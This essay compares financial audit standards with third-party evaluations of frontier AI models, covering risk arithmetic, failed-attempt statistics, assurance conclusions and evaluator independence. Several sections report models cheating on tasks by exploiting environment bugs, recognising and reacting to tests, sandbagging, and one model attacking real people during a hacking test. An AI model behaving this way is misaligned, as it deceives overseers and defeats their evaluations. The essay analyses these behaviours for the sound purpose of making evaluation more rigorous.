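Even with a precise limit and a rule for borderline results, an evaluator still has to decide how much testing to do. Auditors have the same problem with accounts. A supermarket chain may record 40 million sales in a year, and an auditor, who can't check them all, has to decide which ones to examine and when to stop. The general rules for that decision are in *International Standard on Auditing 200*, which the IAASB wrote and the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) publishes.

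### What counts as enough in an audit of accounts

Auditors look for material errors and omissions, meaning those that could affect users' decisions. For a supermarket chain with £2 billion in profits, a missing £300 million is material but a missing £500 is not. The nature of an error can matter as well as its size.

The same idea applies to AI reports. If an evaluator miscounts and reports that a model solved 18 of 40 hacking tasks when it solved 19, few users would act differently, unless the criterion put the limit at 18. Omissions can be worse than miscounts. If the model's tools crashed in half of its attempts and the report omitted this, it would mislead users even if every number in it were right.

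Auditors must also work with professional scepticism, which IFAC defines as a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence. An auditor may accept a document as genuine unless there is reason to doubt it, and need not disregard the managers' past honesty. But believing that the managers are honest doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence. A sceptical AI evaluator who sees a low score reads the records of the failed attempts to find out whether the model lacked the skill, refused the task, lost its connection or stopped halfway.

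An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of error is higher, and less when the evidence is of better quality. More evidence may not make up for poor quality, though. A model's answers to ten thousand multiple-choice questions about viruses would not show whether it could guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure.

### Working backwards from an acceptable risk

In an audit of accounts, engagement risk is called audit risk. Study guides such as the one from PastPaperHero treat it, too, as the product of inherent, control and detection risk. An auditor who knows what audit risk is acceptable can therefore work out how often the audit procedures may miss an error:

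detection risk = audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)

Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5 per cent. The company holds complicated contracts whose value depends on estimates, so the auditor puts inherent risk at 0.8. The company's own checks catch about half of such errors, so control risk is 0.5. The acceptable detection risk is then 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, or 12.5 per cent. The auditor therefore needs procedures that would find at least seven out of eight material errors the company missed.

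IFAC's text lets auditors assess inherent and control risk together. *SA 315* (2023), an Indian auditing standard, requires them to assess each separately. Separate figures would suit AI work better, because the two risks are hard to estimate for different reasons.

### Which of these risks can anyone estimate for a frontier model?

Suppose a developer states that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is below a capability threshold. The material error would be that the model is above it.

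Inherent risk is the chance that such a statement would be wrong if the developer had done no checks. Past cases are a poor guide to this risk because developers have made few such statements, and outsiders often can't tell which ones were wrong. Each new model is also usually more capable than the last, so a claim that was obviously true of a model two years ago may be doubtful for its successor. Evaluators can say that the risk is higher for a model whose previous version nearly reached the threshold, but they have little basis for putting it at 0.3 rather than 0.6.

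Control risk, the chance that the developer's own tests miss the problem, is easier to investigate. An evaluator could repeat some of the tests, or ask the developer to train a harmless hidden skill into copies of a model and see whether the developer's testers find it. If they found the skill in 15 copies out of 20, control risk for skills of that sort would be roughly 25 per cent. That figure might not apply to skills that nobody planted. An evaluator who hasn't examined the developer's tests has no reason to rely on them and should set control risk at 100 per cent.

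Detection risk is the probability that the evaluator's own tests miss an ability that the developer also missed. Part of this risk is due to chance, since a model may fail 20 times and succeed on the next attempt, and evaluators can use statistics to account for that part. The rest comes from badly chosen tasks, weak elicitation or a model that underperforms on purpose, and there is no standard formula for those.

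These uncertainties can make the calculation almost useless. For the same model, competent people could defend inherent and control risks of 0.2 each, or of 0.8 and 0.9. In the first case, the product is 0.04, so the developer's statement meets a 5 per cent target before the evaluator runs any tests. In the second, the evaluator can accept a detection risk of only about 7 per cent.

The multiplication is also valid only if the detection risk is the evaluator's chance of missing an error that the developer has already missed. An evaluator who uses the developer's tasks, software and instructions will tend to miss the same errors. In the example above, a detection risk of 12.5 per cent gave an audit risk of 5 per cent. If the evaluator repeated the developer's tests and missed everything the developer had missed, the detection risk would be 100 per cent and the audit risk 40 per cent. An outside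 evaluator is therefore most useful when it tests in a different way from the developer.

### What a success proves and what a failure proves

If a model breaks into a test network once, that is enough to show it can break into that network, even if later attempts fail or the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. Whether it could break into a real company's network depends on how closely the test network resembles a real one.

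The success must be genuine. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete (METR, 2026). The model often cheated, which METR defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the final measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. METR also thought that the model's instructions could affect how often it cheated. A cheated solution is not evidence of the skill the task was meant to measure, although it may be evidence of another skill, such as finding flaws in software.

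A failure is much weaker evidence than a success. To conclude that a model cannot do something, an evaluator has to claim that no reasonable set of tools, instructions and attempts would have let it succeed. The model may have failed because it refused, was unlucky, or had too little time or a clumsy tool.

### Three hundred failures in a row

Bad luck is the easiest of these explanations to deal with. Suppose a model succeeds on a proportion *p* of attempts and the attempts are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is

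(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest success rate that is reasonably consistent with such a run, a statistician looks for the value of *p* at which the run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if a model fails all of 300 independent attempts, its success rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That confidence figure describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that the model is harmless. A model that succeeded 1 per cent of the time would still fail all 300 attempts in about 4.9 per cent of such tests, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

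A rate of 1 per cent may sound reassuring, but an attacker can try more than once. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. The table shows how much testing it would take to rule out more. Each row assumes that the model's true success rate is right at the upper limit.

| Attempts in the test, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Attacker's chance of a success in 100 attempts |
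|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

(For ten attempts the shortcut gives 30 per cent, which is a little too high, so the table uses the exact formula.)

Real tests of long attacks tend to be near the top of the table. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to a summary of the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By a standard calculation, the 95 per cent interval for its success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent.

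A month later, the institute tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's results of six successes in ten attempts on the same simulation and three in ten on a second one, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. On the first simulation, successes rose from three to six, but two equally able versions could produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is firmer in one respect, because one genuine success is enough to show that the ability exists.

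Testers can learn more from ten attempts if they record how far the model got in each. In the first test, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16, or half the attack. That would have been a useful warning to anyone who knew only that Opus 4.6 ranked below Mythos Preview.

The rule of three also applies only if the attempts are independent, and 300 attempts rarely are. Suppose an evaluator runs a model ten times on each of 30 tasks. If the model always gets the same result on a given task, the repeats add no information, and the evaluator has only 30 observations. The upper limit is then nearly 10 per cent of tasks of that kind, instead of 1 per cent of attempts.

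### Elicitation gaps

All of these calculations apply to the model as the evaluators tested it, with their software, instructions and time limit. Suppose a model with poor tools succeeds on one attempt in a thousand. It has a 74 per cent chance of failing 300 times in a row. If an attacker later builds better tools that raise the success rate to 5 per cent, they can expect five successes in 100 attempts. The evaluators' arithmetic would still be correct, but it would apply to a weaker combination of model and tools than the attacker has.

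Scaffolding is the extra software that lets a model use tools and organise a long piece of work. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the institute's 2025 finding that scaffolding remained a key factor in extending what the most capable systems can do. OpenAI seems to have recognised this when it gave METR a setup guide to its own coding software for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. It also supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's unedited reasoning, all of which would help an evaluator find out why an attempt had failed.

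Some developers are candid about their own elicitation. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 was weak at deception on complex tasks. The argument relied partly on three evaluations of sabotage abilities, but the company said it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of those abilities. The caveat is to the company's credit, and readers have reason to take it at face value. An outsider with less access to the model would need a good reason to be more confident than Anthropic that the evaluations had shown the model's best performance.

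Auditors face a partly similar problem with accounting estimates, where some uncertainty remains however many procedures they carry out. But customers' payments usually show within a year or two whether an estimate of bad debts was right, while a capability score that is too low may go uncorrected until someone finds better tools.

Evaluators can narrow the gap by putting as much effort into elicitation as a serious attacker would, and by reporting how scores changed as they improved the tools. If the last three improvements raised a score from 20 to 31, then to 38 and then to 39 per cent, the score may be levelling off. Readers can't tell this from a report that gives only the final 39 per cent.

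### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently. Three measurements from 2026 suggest that the newest Anthropic models often recognise tests, though each measured something slightly different.

- According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts.
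- For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The judge gave 43 per cent of transcripts a score of 6 or more, meaning that awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent, as cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, pointed out.
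- AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and published the findings on 2 December in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, a figure that also appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

These percentages don't form a trend, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought. The 43 per cent is arguably more worrying than the 96 per cent, because it refers to choices. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how much to discount a good result.

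*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that tried to measure the effect. peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs told them that the task belonged to a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without this statement and 7 per cent with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 and 53 per cent respectively. The work took a couple of days and used only one artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But the design is good because it changes only what the model is told. Evaluators could include a comparison like this in any report on behaviour.

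Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations and examined the model's reasoning. It often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

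According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. The results fit both explanations, so repeating the test wouldn't show which is right.

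Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. This seems right, and it makes tests of behaviour resemble tests of ability, in that users learn much more from a bad result than from a reassuring one.

Most of this evidence concerns alignment, and an evaluator shouldn't apply it to capability scores without an argument for doing so. If a model recognizes that it is taking a capability test, its score is misleading only if it responds by doing worse than it could. Students similarly know when they are taking an exam, and most of them try their best.

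### Models that underperform on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging." The term covers both a model that hides a skill as part of a plan and one that has merely learned during training to answer poorly in situations that look like tests of dangerous skills. In either case, a user of the report sees a low score for a model that has the skill.

Large developers now consider in their assessments whether models might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The sabotage evaluations in Anthropic's 2025 report included one for sandbagging on research tasks. By August 2026, Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from one form of sandbagging was likely to be mitigated. The limitations listed in the report include that models' covert abilities might be stronger, and awareness of evaluations more common, than the company believed. Google's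 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Repeating a test does little about this problem, as some invented figures show. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a model cannot do a certain task. The official gives a 10 per cent chance that it can and would show this in a test, succeeding on 5 per cent of attempts, and another 10 per cent that it can but would always fail on purpose. The model then fails 300 times. A model that was trying would almost never do so, because 0.95³⁰⁰ is about two in ten million, and the official can dismiss that possibility. The two remaining possibilities both predict 300 failures. The chance that the model has the ability is now

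0.10 ÷ (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 0.11

or 11 per cent. It was 20 per cent before the test, so the test was useful. But another 3,000 failures would leave it at 11 per cent, whatever the rule of three might suggest.

To judge whether a model is holding back, evaluators need a different sort of evidence. They can give a copy of the model a little training on correct solutions and see whether its score rises more than that training should explain. They can also compare its scores on harmless and dangerous tasks of similar difficulty, or examine its internal activity. None of these methods is conclusive. A jump after training may mean that the model had been holding back or that it learned something new. To tell which, an evaluator would have to know how the same training affects models that weren't holding back.

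These checks may also get harder. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in May 2026 that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. They drew on a literature review and 25 interviews that AISI's researchers held with experts from developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that tests of unreleased models showed many of the properties overseers rely on weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

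### Short or restricted access

Elicitation, comparisons and examination of a model's internals all take time and access. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. It had access for ten business days, through the same kind of remote interface a customer would use, and gave the model five tasks. METR wanted to find out whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. It called the evaluation preliminary and explained that the work was not meant to verify any claim about compliance with Anthropic's thresholds.

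A practitioner would find it hard to justify thin evidence by saying they had only ten days. IFAC accepts that an audit has to finish within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, but it does not treat difficulty, time or cost alone as a valid reason to omit a procedure that has no alternative or to accept evidence that is less than persuasive. METR narrowed its claim, which is similar to an auditor qualifying an opinion.

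Some outside reviewers never test the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it required no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They described the review as relatively lightweight and expected different terms in future. A review like this can find gaps in an argument, but it can find a false statement in the evidence only if the statement contradicts something else in the same document.

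More access doesn't always produce enough evidence. In autumn 2026, METR studied AI's effect on research inside Anthropic with a high level of access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Redaction alone would not disqualify the work, but the ambiguity of the evidence is a more serious problem. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain. Even a reader who trusts METR completely therefore has reason to treat its conclusions as informed judgements about ambiguous facts.

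Developers can also withhold access altogether. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. In an audit, a refusal can itself be evidence. For example, IFAC expects auditors to take into account managers' refusal to put a statement in writing. A developer may have an innocent reason for excluding an AI evaluator, but a later report that doesn't mention the exclusion leaves out something users would want to know.

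A reassuring finding can also go out of date quickly after the test. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for METR and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

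### A company that deceives its auditor

A defender of AI evaluation could reply that people also try to fool auditors. IFAC admits that ordinary audit procedures may fail to detect a careful fraud, such as when several people collude to falsify documents. Auditors are not trained to authenticate documents and have no power to search a building. The later discovery of a fraud does not by itself show that the auditor failed to follow the standards. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of sandbagging wouldn't prevent a capability evaluation from being an assurance engagement.

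The reply is correct but incomplete, and the comparison fails in some important ways. An auditor who distrusts the managers can check their claims independently, by writing to the bank or counting the stock. An evaluator learns about a model's ability mainly from the model's own performance and has no comparable independent source. The nearest substitute is evidence from the model's internal activity, which researchers are still working out how to interpret.

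Auditors and evaluators also start from different assumptions. Auditors may accept documents as genuine until something makes them suspicious. If an evaluator knows that in 96 per cent of cases a model considered that it might be being tested, the evaluator already has a reason to question the model's good behaviour, though this alone does not call its capability scores into question.

Managers who commit accounting fraud know that the accounts are false, and an honest finance director can sign a statement that the accounts are complete. But an honest AI developer may not know that its model is underperforming, so its signature on a similar statement would be much weaker evidence. A developer might also deceive the evaluator. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, believe that only the highest of their four proposed levels of assurance could rule out material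 deception by the company, and that the top two levels are not yet feasible. An evaluator who could rule out such deception would still have to check whether the model was underperforming.

In other respects, AI evaluators have an advantage over financial auditors. They can copy a model, put it through the same test 300 times and tell it about the test in only half of the runs. They can also retrain a copy or look inside it. Similar methods would probably be useful to fraud auditors, who can't copy a company and rerun its financial year. However, evaluators haven't yet established how often their own methods work.

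### Assurance on narrower claims

A practitioner could still give reasonable assurance that a model *can* do something, because evidence of a success can be conclusive. The evaluator would have to check that the success was genuine, the test environment worked as described and the records were complete. OpenAI's verdict on Astra's hacking ability was partly of this kind, although the successes alone could not settle whether some of the wording in OpenAI's threshold applied.

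Limited assurance is one option for the claim that a model *cannot* do something. It could suit a claim about reporting, for example that a developer has published all the results of its hacking tests and copied them correctly, but it suits a claim about ability less well. If a model might be sandbagging, the evidence may be poor, and promising less confidence in the report doesn't improve it. The possible harm may also be too serious for limited assurance to mean much to users.

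A more promising option is to restrict the claim to stated conditions. An evaluator might report that a named version of a model, with a listed set of tools and up to eight hours for each attempt, solved none of 300 independently chosen tasks. The evaluator could then conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the model's success rate on such tasks under those conditions was below about 1 per cent. A second evaluator could repeat the work and check the calculation. The conclusion would not apply to a model with better tools, and the evaluator should state whether and how they looked for sandbagging.

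The conditions can become so narrow that the conclusion no longer helps anyone. An official deciding on a release wants to know what criminals could do, and criminals are not bound by an eight-hour limit. The evaluator should therefore choose conditions at least as favourable to the model as a real attacker could arrange, and explain the choice. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can still publish the result as a test and leave the official to judge what real attackers could do.

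Restricted conclusions also need an end date or a condition that ends them. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings come with explicit assumptions and conditions of validity, and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. A conclusion about 300 failed attempts with one set of tools would lapse when somebody released much better tools, even if the developer had not changed the model.

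## Checking what the report concludes and which standards bind its author

An assurance practitioner has to state a conclusion in one of a few recognised forms, whereas an evaluator can apply a precise criterion, gather good evidence and still leave readers to draw their own. A reader of an AI report can therefore learn a lot by first checking whether it ends with such a conclusion.

### The forms of an assurance conclusion

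Suppose a developer states that its model solved no more than 10 per cent of the tasks in each of three tests, on hacking, biology and sabotage. A practitioner who examines the statement and finds nothing materially wrong gives an unmodified conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the conclusion might read "in our opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects". For limited assurance, the wording is negative: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the statement is materially wrong.

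How far readers can rely on the negative wording depends on how hard the practitioner looked, so the report has to summarise the work. An AI evaluator may similarly write "we found no evidence that the model can do this". If the evaluator hasn't promised a level of assurance, the work behind that sentence could have taken an afternoon or three months.

A practitioner who runs into a material problem modifies the conclusion. The type of modification depends on whether the problem is an error or a lack of evidence, and on whether it affects one part of the statement or is what accountants call "pervasive", meaning it undermines the whole.

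| The problem | It affects one part of the statement | It is pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The practitioner found a material error | Qualified conclusion: the statement is correct, except that the model solved 14 per cent of the biology tasks | Adverse conclusion: the statement is wrong, because the developer left successful attempts out of all three scores |
| The practitioner could not get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion: the statement is correct, except for any error in the biology score, whose records the developer withheld | Disclaimer of conclusion: the developer withheld the records of all three tests, so the practitioner gives no conclusion |

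As with the accounts of a failing company, each of these conclusions is about the statement, not its subject. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking, a practitioner who agreed would have given an unmodified, or "clean", conclusion even though the model was in OpenAI's highest danger category. In a direct engagement the developer makes no statement, so a practitioner who measured a model at 14 per cent against a limit of 10 per cent would conclude that it had exceeded the limit.

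The word "disclaimer" can also confuse people. In ordinary English it means a caveat, and AI evaluations contain plenty of those. In accountancy it means that the practitioner undertook to reach a conclusion, tried, and couldn't. An evaluator who never undertook to reach a conclusion can't issue a disclaimer in this sense.

### How outside evaluations end

Outside evaluations published in 2026 tend to end with a measurement or a cautious judgement. The table lists four of them, along with what a practitioner would have had to add.

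| Evaluation | How the result reads | What an assurance conclusion would add |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on Claude Mythos Preview | The model completed a simulated 32-step attack in three of ten attempts | A limit to compare with three in ten, and a verdict |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The measured task length depends heavily on how METR treats cheating | An opinion on which treatment fits the criteria, or a disclaimer if nothing can settle it |
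| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | A preliminary evaluation of whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic | A definition of "dramatically" and a stated level of assurance |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 | High-level conclusions about risk, drawn from evidence with several plausible interpretations | A statement of whether the ambiguity is serious enough to qualify the conclusion or prevent one |

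The evaluators don't claim otherwise. METR's caveat about Anthropic's thresholds in its Opus 5.5 report serves readers much as a qualified conclusion would. It differs formally because METR took on a smaller job from the start, while an auditor qualifies a conclusion after finding a problem in the job both sides agreed on.

In an early account of its work, UK AISI went further, saying the science was too new for independent evaluations to act as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It still considered them critical, partly because they give developers a reason to do their best on safety. Evaluators also describe their own work modestly. METR calls two of its recent projects an "independent assessment" and a "brief independent investigation", and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, calls its work "model assessment".

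Developers' own descriptions of the arrangement fit these labels. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), for example, treats outside evaluations as a source of additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. If the outside evaluator supplies only evidence, the developer must draw the conclusion about its own model.

Evaluators who wanted to write a standard report would have trouble finding an agreed form. Participants in a discussion that UK AISI summarised thought templates might be useful but left open how flexible they should be, given the range of evaluations. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, along with any exclusions and the reasons for them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar,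 Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each finding identify the version tested, its permitted uses, its users and the safeguards in place, and that no finding carry over automatically to another setting. A hospital could then see, for example, that an evaluator had tested last spring's version as a coding assistant, and that nobody had tested the current version on patients' notes.

### The comparison with agreed-upon procedures

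Capability evaluations seem to belong with agreed-upon procedures, because they usually report findings and leave the verdict to someone else. An evaluator who reports that a model solved 18 of 40 hacking tasks is doing something quite like an accountant who reports that 57 of 60 invoices had receipts, since neither judges whether the number is good enough.

The comparison works best when the developer supplies the list of tests. Suppose it asks an outsider to rerun eight of its own tests, with the same software and settings, and to report each score. The outsider could do this under the IAASB's standard for agreed-upon procedures with little adjustment. It would have to make clear in its report that it gave no assurance and took no position on whether the eight tests were the right ones. But the Frontier Model Forum counts "methodological independence" among the purposes of outside assessment,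 and a developer can't get that from an outsider who follows its instructions.

Evaluations differ from agreed-upon procedures engagements in that most evaluators choose their own procedures. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client has to acknowledge that the procedures suit its purpose, so the client is responsible if they were a poor choice. When METR or UK AISI designs a test, readers reasonably hold the evaluator responsible for the design. Evaluators also change their procedures when they find something unexpected, whereas an accountant would need the client to agree to a new list.

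The findings involve judgement too. The IAASB expects findings from agreed-upon procedures to be objectively verifiable, meaning that two accountants who carried out the same procedure would report substantially the same thing. A missing receipt meets that test, but METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't, because someone had to decide which of the model's strategies counted as cheating. To make the invoice example comparable, the accountant would have to choose which invoices to examine, decide what counts as a receipt and comment on whether the charity seemed to be hiding anything.

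A typical capability evaluation therefore lies between the two kinds of engagement. The evaluator chooses the procedures, as an assurance practitioner would, but does not give an assurance conclusion. This is a respectable position, and test laboratories have long held it. However, readers may draw the missing conclusion themselves and attribute it to the evaluator. Evaluators could make this less likely by stating, as accountants already do in reports on agreed-upon procedures, that they express no assurance conclusion and that further procedures might have revealed other matters.

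### What binds an accountant who signs

Readers rarely see an auditor's evidence, so their trust in a conclusion depends partly on the rules the auditor had to follow. For accountants, the rules start with the ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants. Its five principles are integrity, objectivity, professional competence and due care, confidentiality, and professional behaviour. For assurance work, accountants must also be independent and look for particular threats to their independence. A "self-review" threat arises when a firm checks something it helped to produce. An "intimidation" threat arises when a client puts pressure on the firm, for example by hinting that it will hire someone else.

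Both threats have counterparts in AI. An evaluator that helped a developer write its biology tests would be reviewing its own work if it later assessed the results. An evaluator that needs early access to the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, even if the developer has never said that access depends on a favorable assessment.

The firm has duties as well as the individual. Under the International Standard on Quality Management 1, an accountancy firm must run a system that covers how it accepts clients, assigns and trains staff, and monitors its own work. Its leaders must evaluate that system at least once a year. For some engagements, including audits of listed companies, a reviewer from outside the team must examine the significant judgements before the firm issues its report, to catch errors the team missed.

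Working papers let other people check the result later. ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to record the procedures, the evidence and the reasoning behind significant judgements in enough detail for an experienced practitioner with no previous connection to the job to understand them. The firm ordinarily assembles the final file within 60 days of the report and keeps it for at least five years. For an AI evaluation, the file would have to include the exact model version, the prompts and tools, the record of every attempt, and the evaluators' reasons for excluding any of them.

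Outside inspection comes from regulators and professional bodies, and varies by country. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit public companies. Its inspectors read the working papers of selected audits and sometimes find serious faults. These inspections cover financial audits, so they would not include an accountant's assurance work on an AI model, though the accountant would still work under the profession's ethics code and quality rules.

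A practitioner from outside the accounting profession who uses ISAE 3000 must name in the report the ethics and quality rules they followed in place of the profession's own, and those rules must be at least as demanding. Readers can easily check whether an evaluator who claims to have followed the standard has done this. Working "in the spirit of" the standard isn't enough, because practitioners may claim compliance only if they have met every relevant requirement.

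### AEF-1 and other rules for AI evaluators

AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The best known is AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, published by the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1 calls for at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals. It also calls for enough computing power to explore, enough time to be thorough, and "analytic autonomy", meaning that the evaluator controls the scope, methods and presentation of the results.

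The conditions also cover money and personal interests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions recusal, in which someone with a conflict of interest stays out of the work, and pay that depends on results. Brundage and colleagues point out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. SecureBio applies principles that expand on AEF-1 to all its model assessments, so at least one evaluator uses the standard in practice.

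Because analytic autonomy leaves the choice of procedures to the evaluator, work that follows AEF-1 closely has little in common with agreed-upon procedures, but that doesn't make it assurance. AEF-1 covers the conditions of a particular evaluation, while an accountancy firm's quality rules also govern what happens between engagements, such as how the firm trains people and what it does when it discovers that a past report was wrong. An evaluator could have a month, full access and complete freedom to publish, in line with AEF-1, and still misread its own data because no colleague checked the analysis. AEF-1 alone would therefore probably not satisfy the "at least as demanding" test in ISAE 3000, although it would meet part of what the test requires on independence.

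Adan and colleagues identify another gap, which is that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator with enough access to be worth assessing. They ask whether evaluators can get such access on their own terms and keep it. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and impersonation and annotated data in Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access were at most partly independent. An institute in that position could honestly vouch for the quality of its tasks, but would find it hard to sign a conclusion about the scores.

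Governments are also producing guidance. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and the European Union, issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. Such guidance helps conscientious evaluators do better work, but it doesn't give anyone the power to discipline evaluators for carelessness.

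The field would need an institution for that. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposes a board that would develop standards for AI audits and keep them up to date. It argues that writing standards without such a board can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and people ignore them while the technology changes. Brundage and colleagues want a more powerful body, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke accreditation. Neither body exists yet, so an AI evaluator that does poor work risks its reputation and its access to models, but not a professional licence.

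### Four levels of AI assurance

Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. The January 2026 paper has dozens of co-authors, some of them from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could carry out such audits. They have a stake in AI auditing, but they also know what current testing involves.

Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the general term. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. In frontier AI auditing, which combines the two, outsiders with deep but secure access to confidential information rigorously check developers' claims about safety and security, and judge the developers' systems and practices by the standards that apply to them. By these definitions, a capability score alone is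 the product of an evaluation.

The definition overlaps with the accountants' but puts more emphasis on access to non-public information. ISAE 3000 does not require such access, so a practitioner could give assurance from public records if they were sufficient, as they might be for a bus service's punctuality. Brundage and colleagues require it because they think public information about AI developers is rarely sufficient.

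Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how deeply the auditors look and how much they take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
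| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Careless practice; selective reporting of favourable results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
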